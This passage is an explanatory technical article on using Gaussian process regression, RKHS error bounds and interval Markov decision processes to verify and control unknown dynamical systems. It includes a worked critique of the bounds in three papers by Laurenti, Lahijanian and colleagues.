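# Luca Laurenti and Morteza Lahijanian on verifying unknown dynamical systems with Gaussian process regression

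## The problem, the papers and the tools they use

Verification of unknown dynamical systems with Gaussian process regression is a method for proving probabilistic statements about a machine or process whose equations of motion are unknown and which engineers can observe only through noisy data. A typical statement is that an aircraft starting in a certain region has at least a 95% probability of reaching its goal without entering a forbidden area. Luca Laurenti, of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), and Morteza Lahijanian, of the University of Colorado Boulder, developed the method with John Jackson and Eric Frew in three main papers between 2020 and 2025.

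### Proofs about models and proofs about systems

Formal verification proves such statements mathematically, whereas testing only checks a sample of cases. It usually relies on model checking, in which an algorithm determines whether a finite model satisfies a specification. The proof is only as reliable as the model. A self-driving car or surgical robot may have no accurate model because some component is a black box, such as a neural network controller, or its equations may be too complicated for the verification tools.

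One remedy is to learn a model from data and verify that, but the proof then applies only to the model. Suppose that a learned model of a car never comes closer than five centimetres to a wall. If the model can misplace the car by ten centimetres, the real car could still hit the wall. If nobody knows how large the error can be, a collision can't be ruled out however far the model stays from the wall. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier method with this problem. It fitted a piecewise-polynomial function to the data and proved that function safe, but there was no straightforward way to extend the result to the system itself.

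The later papers describe the problem more generally. *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (Jackson, Frew, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2021) connects it to the classical question of "how to extend formal guarantees from models to systems". *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems Via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between model-based and data-driven approaches "the key challenge in verifiable autonomy". A project poster, *Formal Methods and Machine Learning for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Lahijanian, Frew and Zamani, 2024), describes machine learning as "powerful, yet fallible" and formal methods as "rigorous, yet inflexible". The group responds by keeping the learned model, proving a limit on its error, and accounting for that limit in every later step of the proof.

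### The authors and the three papers

Laurenti has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford and is now a tenure-track assistant professor and co-director of the HERALD Delft AI Lab, according to TU Delft's *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti* page. Lahijanian, once a research scientist in the same Oxford department, is an associate professor, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Lahijanian, Morteza* page, and directs a group there that works on assured autonomous systems. Frew, also a professor at Colorado, has built and deployed autonomous robots for more than twenty years. Jackson, the first author of all three papers, did his doctorate at Colorado and now publishes as John Skovbekk, so the 2025 paper appears under that surname.

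The group published the 2020 paper that December at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. It covers only safety, the requirement that the system stay inside a given set. Its method verifies the system using an abstraction, a finite model that covers every behaviour of the continuous system. As far as the group knew, this was the first abstraction-based verification method that did not assume known dynamics.

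The 2021 paper, from the ACM conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control, moves from checking a system to controlling it. Its method produces a strategy, a rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far. The method also allows for random disturbances in the motion, and an engineer who has a partial model can use it.

The 2025 paper, in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, returns to verification with a much more expressive language for stating requirements. It also derives formal limits for two constants in the error bound that other researchers had often set by rule of thumb. The preprint was first posted on 31 December 2021 and revised in July 2024, and the journal issue is dated August 2025.

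### Two models of an unknown system

The 2020 and 2025 papers describe the system in discrete time steps k:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), a(k))
y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the state, a list of n numbers such as position and heading, and a(k) is the action, which comes from a finite set. The unknown function f describes the motion. The controller receives only y(k), the state plus measurement noise v(k).

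The motion in this model is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same place. The results are still probabilities, for two reasons. The controller acts on y, so the noise influences which action it takes. Also, f is unknown and the samples of it are noisy, so a statement about where f sends a state can hold only with some probability, even when the action is fixed.

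The 2021 paper has a different equation:

x(k+1) = f_u(x(k)) + g_u(x(k)) + v(k)

The letter u marks the current mode, and the controller can switch between finitely many modes. In each mode, f_u is the known part of the motion and g_u is the unknown part. The noise v now acts on the system itself, and the controller measures the state exactly. An engineer who has only a linear approximation of a nonlinear machine would use it as f_u, and g_u would cover everything it omits. With no model at all, f_u is zero. The unknown part is learned from observed transitions. If the system starts at x in mode u and arrives at x⁺, the difference x⁺ − f_u(x) equals g_u(x) + v, which is a noisy measurement of g_u at x.

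| | 2020 paper | 2021 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | deterministic, unknown | random, may be partly known | deterministic, unknown |
| Observation | state plus noise | exact state | state plus noise |
| Noise | bounded, zero mean | tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, known distribution | tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, known scale |
| Requirement | safety | LTLf formula | PCTL formula |
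| Question | does it hold under every strategy? | which strategy makes it most likely? | does it hold under every strategy? |

The first model also covers a system that already has a controller. In the first preprint of the 2025 paper, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) remark that one can treat the machine and a black-box controller, such as a neural network, as a single closed loop. Then f no longer depends on the action, only on the state.

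In the 2020 and 2025 papers, each data point has the form (xᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the starting state, known without noise, and yᵢ is a noisy measurement of f(xᵢ, aᵢ). Noise-free starting states are easy to get in a simulation, but a robot in the field would need a better instrument during data collection than the noisy sensor it relies on afterwards.

### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process (GP) regression fits a function to noisy data. At every point it returns a prediction (the posterior mean) and a measure of uncertainty (the posterior standard deviation). Its inferences between the data points depend on a kernel κ(x, x′), which measures how strongly the values of the unknown function at x and x′ are related. The papers mostly use the squared exponential kernel. In one dimension, with its length scale and height both set to 1, this is κ(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It equals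 1 when the points coincide, about 0.61 when they are one unit apart and about 0.01 when they are three units apart.

Take d measurements, and let Y be the list of measured values. Let K be the d × d table of kernel values between all pairs of data points, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new point x and each data point, I the identity matrix and λ a number that stands for the noise variance. The posterior mean and variance at x are

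μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ Y
σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its value before any data, κ(x, x), minus the reduction due to the data. Y does not occur in the second formula, so for a given kernel and λ, the uncertainty σ(x) depends on where the measurements lie but not on their values.

For example, let the state be a single number, let λ = 0.25, and suppose the only measurement is that the system went from 0 to about 1. Then K + λI is 1.25. At x = 0 the posterior mean is 1/1.25 = 0.8, a little below the measured value because the formula allows for noise, and the standard deviation is about 0.45. At x = 1 the mean is about 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.84. At x = 3 the measurement has almost no influence, so the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is back to 1. Adding a second measurement, that the system went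 from 2 to about 0.5, raises the mean at x = 1, halfway between the two starting points, to 0.66 and lowers the standard deviation there to 0.68.

Each combination of state component and action needs its own regression, so a two-dimensional system with four actions needs eight.

In textbooks, the standard deviation σ gives a confidence interval directly, but this requires the unknown function to be a random draw from the Gaussian process and the noise to be Gaussian. The group assumes neither. It uses μ as the learned model and σ to compute a separate error bound. This bound relies on an assumed limit on how large the unknown function can be and how sharply it can vary. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an unrestricted function could take any value between two data points.

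### Interval Markov decision processes

The regression yields a model on a continuous space, but model checking needs a finite one. The method therefore divides the region of interest into small cells and treats each cell as one state of a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. These probabilities cannot be computed exactly here, so the method uses an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which gives a lower and an upper bound for each. For every state and action, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, because otherwise no probability distribution could satisfy them.

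An example system has three states: a start q₁, a goal q₂ and an unsafe state q₃. Once it reaches q₂ or q₃, it stays there. From q₁ it has two actions, a and b.

| Action in q₁ | Stay in q₁ | Reach q₂ | Enter q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.2 |

A strategy picks the action. An adversary, an imagined opponent, then picks probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to 1. For action a, it could choose 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 in the order of the columns, or 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Once both have chosen, the result is an ordinary Markov chain, in which every path has a definite probability.

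The adversary represents everything the model leaves undetermined, and assuming it is hostile gives the worst case. In that case, action a reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.3, so a cautious strategy takes a, even though b has the higher best-case probability (0.9 against 0.8). The adversary may also choose differently each time the system returns to q₁. This is reasonable because a cell contains infinitely many continuous states, and the system may re-enter it at a different point.

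### What the specifications can express

A specification refers to labelled regions of the state space, such as an obstacle O or a goal G. The simplest is the safety requirement in the 2020 paper, which is that the system must stay in the safe set for T steps, where T may be infinite. A reach-avoid requirement is that the system must reach G and stay out of O until it does.

Temporal logic combines such pieces into larger requirements with operators like "next", "until", "eventually" and "globally". The 2021 paper uses linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), where a trace is the sequence of labels that the system passes through. One of its formulas requires the system to avoid the obstacle and visit two destinations in either order. A run succeeds as soon as its trace so far satisfies the formula, provided the system has stayed in the region of interest, so a robot that visits both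 destinations and then hits the obstacle has still succeeded. A formula that required only permanent avoidance would be satisfied at the first step. LTLf as used there therefore suits tasks that finish, and perpetual safety needs the formulations in the other two papers.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the language of the 2025 paper, puts probability thresholds inside the formula. The reach-avoid requirement becomes P≥0.95[¬O U G], meaning that with probability at least 0.95, the system stays out of O until it reaches G. Thresholds can also nest. In the preprint, Jackson and colleagues give the example of reaching a target with probability at least 0.95 while passing only through safe regions, or through regions from which the chance of entering an unsafe set in the next step is below 0.01. LTLf cannot state that inner condition, because in the 2021 paper a single probability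 applies to the whole run. The abstraction does not depend on PCTL, which the group chose mainly because a tool for checking it on IMDPs already existed.

### From data to three sets of starting states

The method takes a dataset, a region of interest and a specification, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit the unknown dynamics with GP regression.
2. Bound the learning error, the largest distance between the posterior mean and the true dynamics over each cell.
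3. Build the IMDP, with intervals wide enough to cover both that error and the coarseness of the cells.
4. Check the specification on the IMDP, or compute a strategy that makes its satisfaction as likely as possible in the worst case.

Lahijanian and colleagues describe a further stage of the wider project, in which the system runs and collects new data to tighten the error bounds.

For each cell, the fourth step gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the requirement. The 2020 paper reports these bounds. The two later papers compare them with a threshold and sort the starting states into three sets. A cell goes into the "yes" set if its lower bound meets the threshold, and into the "no" set if its upper bound is below it. All other cells are undecided. A "no" means that the probability of success is too low, though some runs from the cell may still succeed.

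Suppose the requirement in the three-state example is to reach the goal in one step. Verification has to allow for both actions, so the probability of reaching the goal from q₁ is bounded by 0.3 and 0.9. The state therefore meets a threshold of 0.25, fails one of 0.95, and is undecided at 0.5. Synthesis can choose action a, which narrows the bounds to 0.6 and 0.8, so q₁ then meets the 0.5 threshold.

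A "no" guarantees less in the 2021 paper than in the 2025 one. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound covers every strategy, so a "no" means that none of them can meet the threshold. In the 2021 paper, the upper bound covers only the computed strategy, so another strategy might still meet the threshold. For example, at a threshold of 0.85, q₁ is in the "no" set because the cautious strategy chooses action a, which succeeds with probability at most 0.8, even though action b might succeed with probability 0.9.

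## How far the learned model can be from the real system

Every guarantee the method gives depends on its bound on the learning error. If that bound is too small, a guarantee can be false even when every later step is correct.

### Why the regression's own uncertainty is not enough

A textbook 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average over functions drawn at random from the prior, the Gaussian process that describes the function before any data. A machine has one fixed set of dynamics, and for that function the interval may fail far more than 5% of the time. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the regression's estimates are Bayesian, whereas control with safety guarantees needs frequentist bounds, which hold for a fixed function with a stated probability over the noise.

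In place of the random draw, the group makes an assumption about the size of the function. Take copies of the kernel centred at various points zᵢ, multiply each by a number cᵢ and add them up. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all such sums and their limits. The RKHS norm of a sum f is

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ κ(zᵢ, zⱼ))

The group assumes that each component of the dynamics, under each action, has a norm of at most a known number B. With the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. The norm also limits how steep a function can be, as Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) note in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. For a length scale of 1, the steepest slope is at most the norm.

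Skovbekk and colleagues consider this assumption not overly restrictive, because functions in the squared exponential space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the space does not contain all of those continuous functions. Each function in the space is analytic (it equals its own power series), so it has only one analytic extension beyond the region, and that extension fades to zero far away. Linear functions, other polynomials, sines and cosines do not fade, so they lie outside the space and have no finite norm. The 2020 and 2025 papers both test the method on linear systems with the squared exponential kernel and a prior mean of zero, so those examples strictly violate the assumption. Adding a linear term to the kernel would fix this for the linear systems.

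### The bound and its terms

The error bound comes from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks a point, observes a noisy reward and tries to find the best point. According to *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), it is perhaps the best-known concentration result in Hilbert spaces. Skovbekk and colleagues use it in the following form. Given d measurements and λ = 1 + 2/d, with probability at least 1 − δ,

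|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x in the region, where

β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Γ is an upper limit on the information gain, a measure of how much d measurements can reveal about the function. The inequality holds at all points at once, so it covers every state in a cell.

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove the bound by splitting the error into two parts. The first would remain even if the measurements were perfect, because the regression smooths the data and has to estimate values between the data points. This part is at most Bσ(x). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernels* (2025) explains that σ(x) is the worst-case error for a function of norm 1, so the error for a function of norm B is at most B times as large. The second part comes from the noise, and the square-root term bounds it.

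The information gain is ½ log det(I + K/λ) for the most informative choice of d points. Its exact value is hard to compute, so Skovbekk and colleagues use Hadamard's inequality, by which the determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is at most 1 + s/λ, where s is the largest value of κ(x, x). This gives

Γ = d log(1 + s/λ)

Their definition omits the factor ½, so Γ is at least twice as large as necessary. This loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

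If R = 0.01 (the noise level in their experiments), s = 1 and δ = 0.05, then with 500 data points λ is 1.004, Γ is about 346 and β is about B + 0.26. B is at least 1 for a function that reaches a height of 1, and often much more, so it makes up most of β.

The dependence on δ is even weaker. Solving for δ when the allowed error is ε gives

δ = exp(Γ + 1 − (ε/σ − B)² / (2R²))

whenever this is at most 1. For smaller ε, the theorem guarantees nothing. If B = 1, the guarantee starts at an allowed error of 1.2633σ, where δ = 1. At 1.2644σ, δ has fallen to 0.05, and at 1.2685σ it is one in a million. An increase of 0.4% in the allowed error thus takes the bound from no confidence to near certainty. By the same arithmetic, a mistake of 1% in B matters more than the whole range of δ, and δ does not include the chance that B is wrong.

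The theorem also fixes λ, the noise variance used in the regression, at about 1, which is about ten thousand times the true value of 0.0001. One measurement at a point therefore lowers σ there from 1 to only about 0.71, whereas with λ = 0.0001 σ would fall to 0.01. Even if all 500 measurements were at the same point, σ there would be about 0.045, and the error bound for B = 1 would be about 0.057.

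With this Γ, more data tightens the bound only up to a point. Γ grows in proportion to d, while σ can shrink no faster than 1/√d, so the noise part of the bound never falls below about 1.18R. Skovbekk and colleagues remark that infinite data could drive the error to zero, but the bound could reach zero only with a sharper Γ. For the squared exponential kernel, Chowdhury and Gopalan cite an information gain that grows only as a power of log d, which would be slow enough.

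### An extra factor in the 2020 and 2021 papers

The two earlier papers cite the same theorem but print a different β. In the 2020 paper it is

β = (σᵥ/√λ)(B + σᵥ√(2(Γ + 1 + log(1/δ))))

where σᵥ is the limit on the size of the noise. The 2021 paper has an equivalent factor, which is still there in a version updated after the conference. With noise of 0.01 and λ close to 1, the factor makes the error bound about a hundred times smaller. The theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan contains no such factor, and neither does the 2025 paper.

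An example with a single measurement shows that the factor cannot be right. Suppose the true function is one bump of height 1 centred at 0, so that B = 1, and it is measured once at 0 with noise of at most 0.01. With d = 1, λ is 3, the posterior mean at 0 is about 0.25 and the error is about 0.75. At δ = 0.05, the original theorem gives an error bound of 0.89, which covers this error, but the extra factor reduces the bound to 0.005, which is far too small. This happens because the factor also shrinks the B term, which covers the error that would remain even with perfect measurements.

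The consequences could be large for the 2020 experiments, which used 1,000 data points and mostly allowed an error of 0.12. With a kernel of height 1, σ never exceeds 1, so the printed β would give an error bound below 0.12 at every point, even far from any data, for any B up to about 11. With the correct β and B = 1, σ would have to be below about 0.087 for the same guarantee. A second discrepancy partly offsets the first, because the paper's theorem on transition probabilities uses √β where its lemma uses β. For B = 1, this raises the multiplier from 0.014 to 0.12, but the correct value is 1.37.

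If the group computed its results with either printed formula, the cited theorem does not support the probabilities in the 2020 paper, and the extra factor raises the same problem for the 2021 paper. The verdicts may still be true, since the real learning error may have been small, but supporting them would require a new calculation with the correct β, which would widen the intervals and probably leave more cells undecided. The theorem also assumes a kernel chosen in advance, but the 2020 group tuned its kernel to the data it used for the regression. Skovbekk and colleagues avoid this by fixing the kernel's length scale and height at 1.

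### The proposed limit on B

Since B dominates the bound, the guarantee is only as good as the value chosen for it. Skovbekk and colleagues criticise other work for using ad hoc approximations, which "strictly speaking, revokes the correctness of the resulting guarantees". Their alternative, Proposition 2 of the 2025 paper, is a formula:

‖f‖ ≤ sup|f| / √(inf κ)

Here sup|f| is the largest absolute value of f on the region, and inf κ is the smallest kernel value between any two points in the region. Jackson and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that the function's maximum and the kernel would yield such a limit.

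The formula is false. Its proof starts from the correct theorem that ‖f‖ is the smallest c for which c²κ(x, x′) − f(x)f(x′) is itself a kernel. A kernel must be positive semidefinite, which means that for any points xᵢ and numbers bᵢ, the sum over all pairs of bᵢbⱼ times the kernel's value at (xᵢ, xⱼ) is not negative. But the c chosen in the proof only makes the expression non-negative for each pair separately. This is not sufficient, because the numbers bᵢ can have different signs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has only positive entries, but with b = (1, −1) the sum is 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2.

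A counterexample needs only two bumps. On the interval from 0 to 0.459, with the squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, let

f(x) = 10(κ(x, 0) − κ(x, 0.459))

The kernel value between the two endpoints is 0.90. The function falls steadily from 1 at the left end to −1 at the right, so its largest absolute value is 1. By the definition of the norm, ‖f‖² = 100(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.90) = 20, and ‖f‖ is about 4.47. The formula gives 1/√0.90, or about 1.05. The slope alone shows that this is too small, because the function falls by 2 over a distance of 0.459, an average slope of about 4.4.

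The error bound then fails too. If f is measured once at each end of the interval, with noise of at most 0.01, the posterior mean at 0 is about 0.05 (with d = 2, λ is 2). The true value is 1, so the learning error there is about 0.95. With B = 1.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem would limit this error to 0.79. The correct B gives a limit of 3.29, which is valid but loose.

In practice, an engineer doesn't know sup|f| either. Skovbekk and colleagues propose estimating it by adding one known value of f to the steepest slope times the diameter of the region. In the counterexample, this gives at most 3.05 for the numerator and 3.2 for B, which is still too small.

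The formula also fails on larger regions. On a square with sides of length 4, the smallest kernel value is e⁻¹⁶, so the formula multiplies sup|f| by e⁸, or about 3,000. Some functions in the space stay between −1 and 1 but oscillate with slopes steeper than 3,000, so their norms exceed the formula's bound. No formula based only on sup|f| can work, because sup|f| does not limit how fast f oscillates.

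For smoother functions, 3,000 times sup|f| may well exceed the true norm, but using it as B makes the error bound too loose to be useful. The nonlinear example in the 2025 paper has 16,384 cells with sides of 0.03125, which together cover the same area as a square 4 units wide. With its 2,000 data points, σ cannot fall below about 0.022, so the error bound would be at least 67 times sup|f|. The formula, applied to the whole square with a length scale of 1, cannot have produced the verdicts in that example, so the group must have used a smaller B. The paper does not give its values of B. It reports only that the group selected an upper bound on the numerator for each example and, in the largest example, computed separate constants for each small region. On small regions the multiplier is close to 1, as in the counterexample.

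The problem is limited to the choice of B. Jackson and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their result on transition probabilities doesn't require the RKHS assumption, only a valid bound on the distance between the posterior mean and the true function. Skovbekk and colleagues likewise note that their abstraction could use other learning methods with sound error bounds. An engineer who has a valid B from another source can put it into β and keep the rest of the method. Without one, the guarantees are conditional on B being at least as large as the true norm.

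### Other error bounds and the problem of knowing B

An engineer can avoid B by accepting the assumption that the group rejected, which is that the function is a random draw from the prior. If the noise is also Gaussian, Jackson and colleagues suggest using a 2019 error bound by Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche. But the engineer may find this assumption about where the dynamics came from just as hard to justify as a limit on the norm.

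Another approach keeps the RKHS but assumes more about the noise. In *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) derive bounds for noise that never exceeds a fixed size. In their benchmarks, these were consistently smaller than existing bounds, and with kernels built from neural networks they could be smaller than the noise in the samples. Reed and colleagues also combined the new bounds with stochastic barrier functions, which put an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe set without dividing the space into cells, and reported a significant improvement in the safety probabilities.

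The two-measurement example shows why bounded noise can help so much. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the noise can shift it by at most the noise limit times the sum of the absolute weights. At x = 0 this is 0.005, whereas the noise part of the Chowdhury–Gopalan bound is 0.023. The larger gain comes from reducing λ, which is possible because this direct calculation works for any positive value. With λ = 0.0001, σ at x = 0 falls from 0.73 to 0.01 and the total error limit from 3.29 to about 0.055. B times σ still accounts for 0.045 of this, so treating the noise better doesn't remove the need for B. More recent deterministic bounds for bounded noise cover several outputs at once, but they also assume an RKHS.

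The same limitation applies to sharper inequalities for random noise. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a Bernstein-type bound, which accounts for the noise variance. It classifies the Chowdhury–Gopalan result as a Hoeffding-type bound that ignores differences in noise level between points. A sharper noise term matters most when measurements are very noisy. In the 2025 paper's experiments, with noise of 0.01 and up to 2,000 data points per regression, such a term would lower β by at most about 0.53 at δ = 0.05.

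Critics regard the need to know B in advance as a severe practical limitation of this family of methods. In bandit problems, a poor guess usually only worsens performance. Chowdhury and Gopalan themselves set the information gain to 1 in a test on temperature sensors, a value they found by cross-validation. In verification, the proof assumes that these constants are correct, so a poor guess can invalidate the guarantee.

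Exact measurements can rule out a proposed B that is too small. Among all functions that pass through a set of exact measurements Y, the smallest norm is √(YᵀK⁻¹Y), so the true function's norm is at least that. In the counterexample, exact measurements at the two ends give 4.47, which rules out B = 1.05. But no finite dataset can establish that B is large enough, because the function may oscillate between the measured points. Estimating B from data therefore requires a further assumption about how the function behaves between those points.

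Engineers could be better placed to judge a limit on how quickly a machine's response changes with its state than a bound on an RKHS norm, because the limit often has a direct physical meaning and the norm does not. One proposed alternative therefore combines kernel methods with geometric assumptions of this sort instead of a norm bound. A more modest option is to keep the existing method, repeat the verification with increasing values of the norm bound B, and report the largest value for which each verdict still holds.

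## From the learned model to intervals, verdicts and strategies

Even with a valid error bound, the method must produce a finite model whose transition intervals account for both the learning error and the size of the cells.

### Cells and their images

The cells that make up the region of interest, X, do not overlap, and none crosses the border of a labelled region, so each cell lies either wholly inside an obstacle or wholly outside it. One extra state represents everything outside X. This state is absorbing, so the system never leaves it once it enters. Otherwise, a run that left X and came back could count as a success.

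For each cell and action, the method then computes the image, the set of points to which the posterior mean sends the cell's states. Skovbekk and colleagues use a branch-and-bound search, which splits the cell into smaller pieces, bounds the mean on each, and stops when the bounds are close enough (within 0.001, for example) or the search reaches a maximum depth. The same search bounds the largest posterior standard deviation in the cell, which determines the failure probability δ for any allowed error ε. The proof still holds if the computed image is slightly too large, because a larger image can only widen the intervals.

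### The transition bounds

If the learning error is at most ε, the real next state lies within ε of its predicted position in each component. The method therefore compares the image with two versions of the target cell, one shrunk by ε on every side and one enlarged by ε. The real system must land in the target if the image fits inside the shrunken version, and must miss the target if the image lies entirely outside the enlarged one.

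Let pᵢ be the probability that the error in component i stays within εᵢ over the whole starting cell, which is at least 1 − δᵢ. Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper then amounts to

lower bound = p₁p₂…pₙ if the image fits inside the shrunken target, otherwise 0
upper bound = 1 − p₁p₂…pₙ if the image misses the enlarged target, otherwise 1

The proof splits the probability into two cases. If the error stays within ε, the geometry determines the outcome. Otherwise, the proof assumes the worst case, which is a miss for the lower bound and a hit for the upper bound. Multiplying the pᵢ also requires the errors in different components to be independent. The proof justifies this by the independence of the noise components, which the 2020 paper assumes explicitly but the 2025 problem statement omits. Independence makes little difference to the bound. With two components at δ = 0.01, the product is 0.9801,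 and a bound that does not require independence gives 0.98.

The theorem holds for any ε, and the 2025 paper chooses a separate one for each pair of cells. Each ε is meant to be as large as possible without changing the result of the geometric test, because a larger allowed error has a smaller failure probability. Proposition 4 sets εᵢ to the smallest distance in component i between the boundary of the image and the boundary of the target.

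Taken literally, this rule fails in two or more dimensions. Suppose a target lies to the right of the image at the same height. The vertical distance is then zero, and because the error bound cannot guarantee zero error, the upper bound becomes 1. But the horizontal gap alone keeps the enlarged target away from the image, so the vertical ε could be as large as needed. The formula also gives zero in every component when the image lies inside a rectangular target. The group presumably meant the distance between facing sides, since its experiments produced useful intervals.

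### One cell of the rotation system

One of the test systems in the 2020 paper rotates and contracts the plane:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂
x₂′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂

Jackson and colleagues divided the safe square, from −4 to 4 in both directions, into 1,024 cells of side 0.25 and mostly used ε = 0.12. If the learned mean equals the true function, the cell with both coordinates between 1 and 1.25 has an image inside the rectangle [0.4, 0.725] × [0.9, 1.125], which overlaps four cells. Extending the rectangle by ε on every side gives [0.28, 0.845] × [0.78, 1.245], which overlaps six.

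The image is wider than a cell, so none of the six cells contains it, and each gets the interval from 0 to 1. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, a 2024 paper on a related abstraction, notes that a reachable set rarely fits inside a single cell unless the dynamics contract and the grid lines up with them. With δ = 0.01 per component, each of the other 1,018 cells gets an upper bound of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The outside state gets the same upper bound, because its interval is the complement of the interval for landing in X.

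The system therefore stays safe for one step with probability at least 0.9801. If every cell it visited had the same bound, the guarantee for ten steps would be 0.9801¹⁰, or about 0.82.

The intervals permit something much worse, because they limit the probability of each unlikely destination to 0.0199 but do not limit the total. Since 51 × 0.0199 is more than 1, the adversary can ignore the six plausible cells and spread all the probability over 51 implausible ones. Two opposite corners of the square contain 96 cells from which the model gives no guarantee of even one more safe step. By choosing destinations from these cells and the outside state, the adversary reduces the guaranteed probability of staying safe for two steps to zero.

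This happens because an IMDP cannot record that the six plausible cells together receive at least 0.9801. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) addresses the same weakness with models that also bound the probability of reaching clusters of cells. For the same partition, these models provably give a higher guaranteed probability and a narrower range.

A smaller δ also helps, and it barely increases the error bound. In this example, with B = 1, raising ε from 0.12 to 0.1203 brings δ below one in a million. The implausible destinations together then receive a probability of at most about 0.002 per step. The method therefore needs failure probabilities far smaller than a conventional 1%.

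### Robust value iteration

Once the intervals are in place, the method works backwards from the end of the run. Let p̌ₖ(q) be the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal from cell q within k steps. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in forbidden cells. Everywhere else it starts at 0 for k = 0 and follows

p̌ₖ(q) = min over actions a, min over adversary's choices θ, of Σ θ(q′) p̌ₖ₋₁(q′)

The inner minimum is easy to compute. The algorithm sorts the possible next states from worst to best, gives each its lower bound, and then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper bounds. The upper value p̂ₖ follows the same recursion with maxima. (The 2020 paper prints p̌ₖ₋₁ on the right-hand side of this upper recursion, where it should be p̂ₖ₋₁. The 2025 paper has the correct form.)

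In the earlier three-state example, the adversary chooses probabilities under action b of 0.5 for staying in q₁, 0.3 for reaching the goal and 0.2 for entering the unsafe state. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is therefore 0.3 in one step, 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 in two and 0.525 in three, with a limit of 0.6. Action a gives higher values, so b determines the lower bound in verification. The upper bounds are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, with a limit of 1.

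Skovbekk and colleagues state that such values reach their limit after finitely many steps, but the values here never reach it. The lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal rises towards its limit, so it is still valid if the computation stops early. The upper bound also rises, so stopping early makes it slightly too small and could put a cell in the "no" set by mistake. For safety requirements, stopping early can instead make the lower bound too optimistic. A tool should therefore bound the difference between the computed value and its limit.

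The IMDP does not include measurement noise. This does not matter for verification, because noise affects only the choice of action. The recursion already uses the worst action at every step, and a random mixture of actions cannot give a worse result than the worst action alone.

### Computing a strategy

Synthesis replaces the minimum over actions with a maximum and keeps the hostile adversary. The controller also needs to keep track of what it has already done, because the right action in a cell can depend on it. For example, if the requirement is to avoid an obstacle and visit two destinations, the same cell can call for different actions depending on which destination remains.

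Jackson and colleagues translate the LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a run and tracks progress. Five automaton states are enough for this example: neither destination visited, only the first, only the second, both, and failure. The method pairs each IMDP state with each automaton state. The grid has 1,024 cells plus the outside state, so the product has 5,125 states. Satisfying the formula now means reaching a product state in which the automaton accepts, a problem that value iteration can solve.

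As printed, the product updates the automaton with the label of the cell the system is leaving. The initial state already accounts for the first cell's label, so the automaton reads that label twice. This is harmless for the paper's three formulas, but it would give wrong results for a formula with the operator "next". Using the label of the cell the system enters would fix it.

The resulting strategy maximises the worst-case probability of success. To apply it to the real system, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state, updates the automaton and looks up the action. This requires observing the state exactly, which the 2021 model assumes is possible. With a noisy sensor, the controller could pick the wrong cell. Skovbekk and colleagues leave synthesis under measurement noise to future work.

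The group calls the strategy near-optimal and bounds how far it can fall short of the best possible one. They compute the guaranteed value p̌ for a hostile adversary, and an optimistic value p̂* for a helpful adversary and the most favourable actions. The probability under the computed strategy and the best achievable probability both lie between these values, so the two probabilities differ by at most p̂* − p̌.

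In the three-state example with no time limit, the cautious strategy always takes action a and guarantees 2/3. The optimistic value is 1, reached with action b, so this guarantee could be up to 1/3 below the optimum.

The gap can be as large as 1, which makes the "near-optimal" guarantee meaningless. Jackson and colleagues report a significant number of such states in one example. One cause is a cell whose image overlaps the cell itself. The probability of staying in the cell can then range from 0 to 1, so the hostile adversary can keep the system there forever, even if the real system would pass through in a few steps. A strategy with a gap of 1 may still be good, but the model can't be used to determine how good. More data or smaller cells may reduce the gap.

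### The error in the 2021 transition bound

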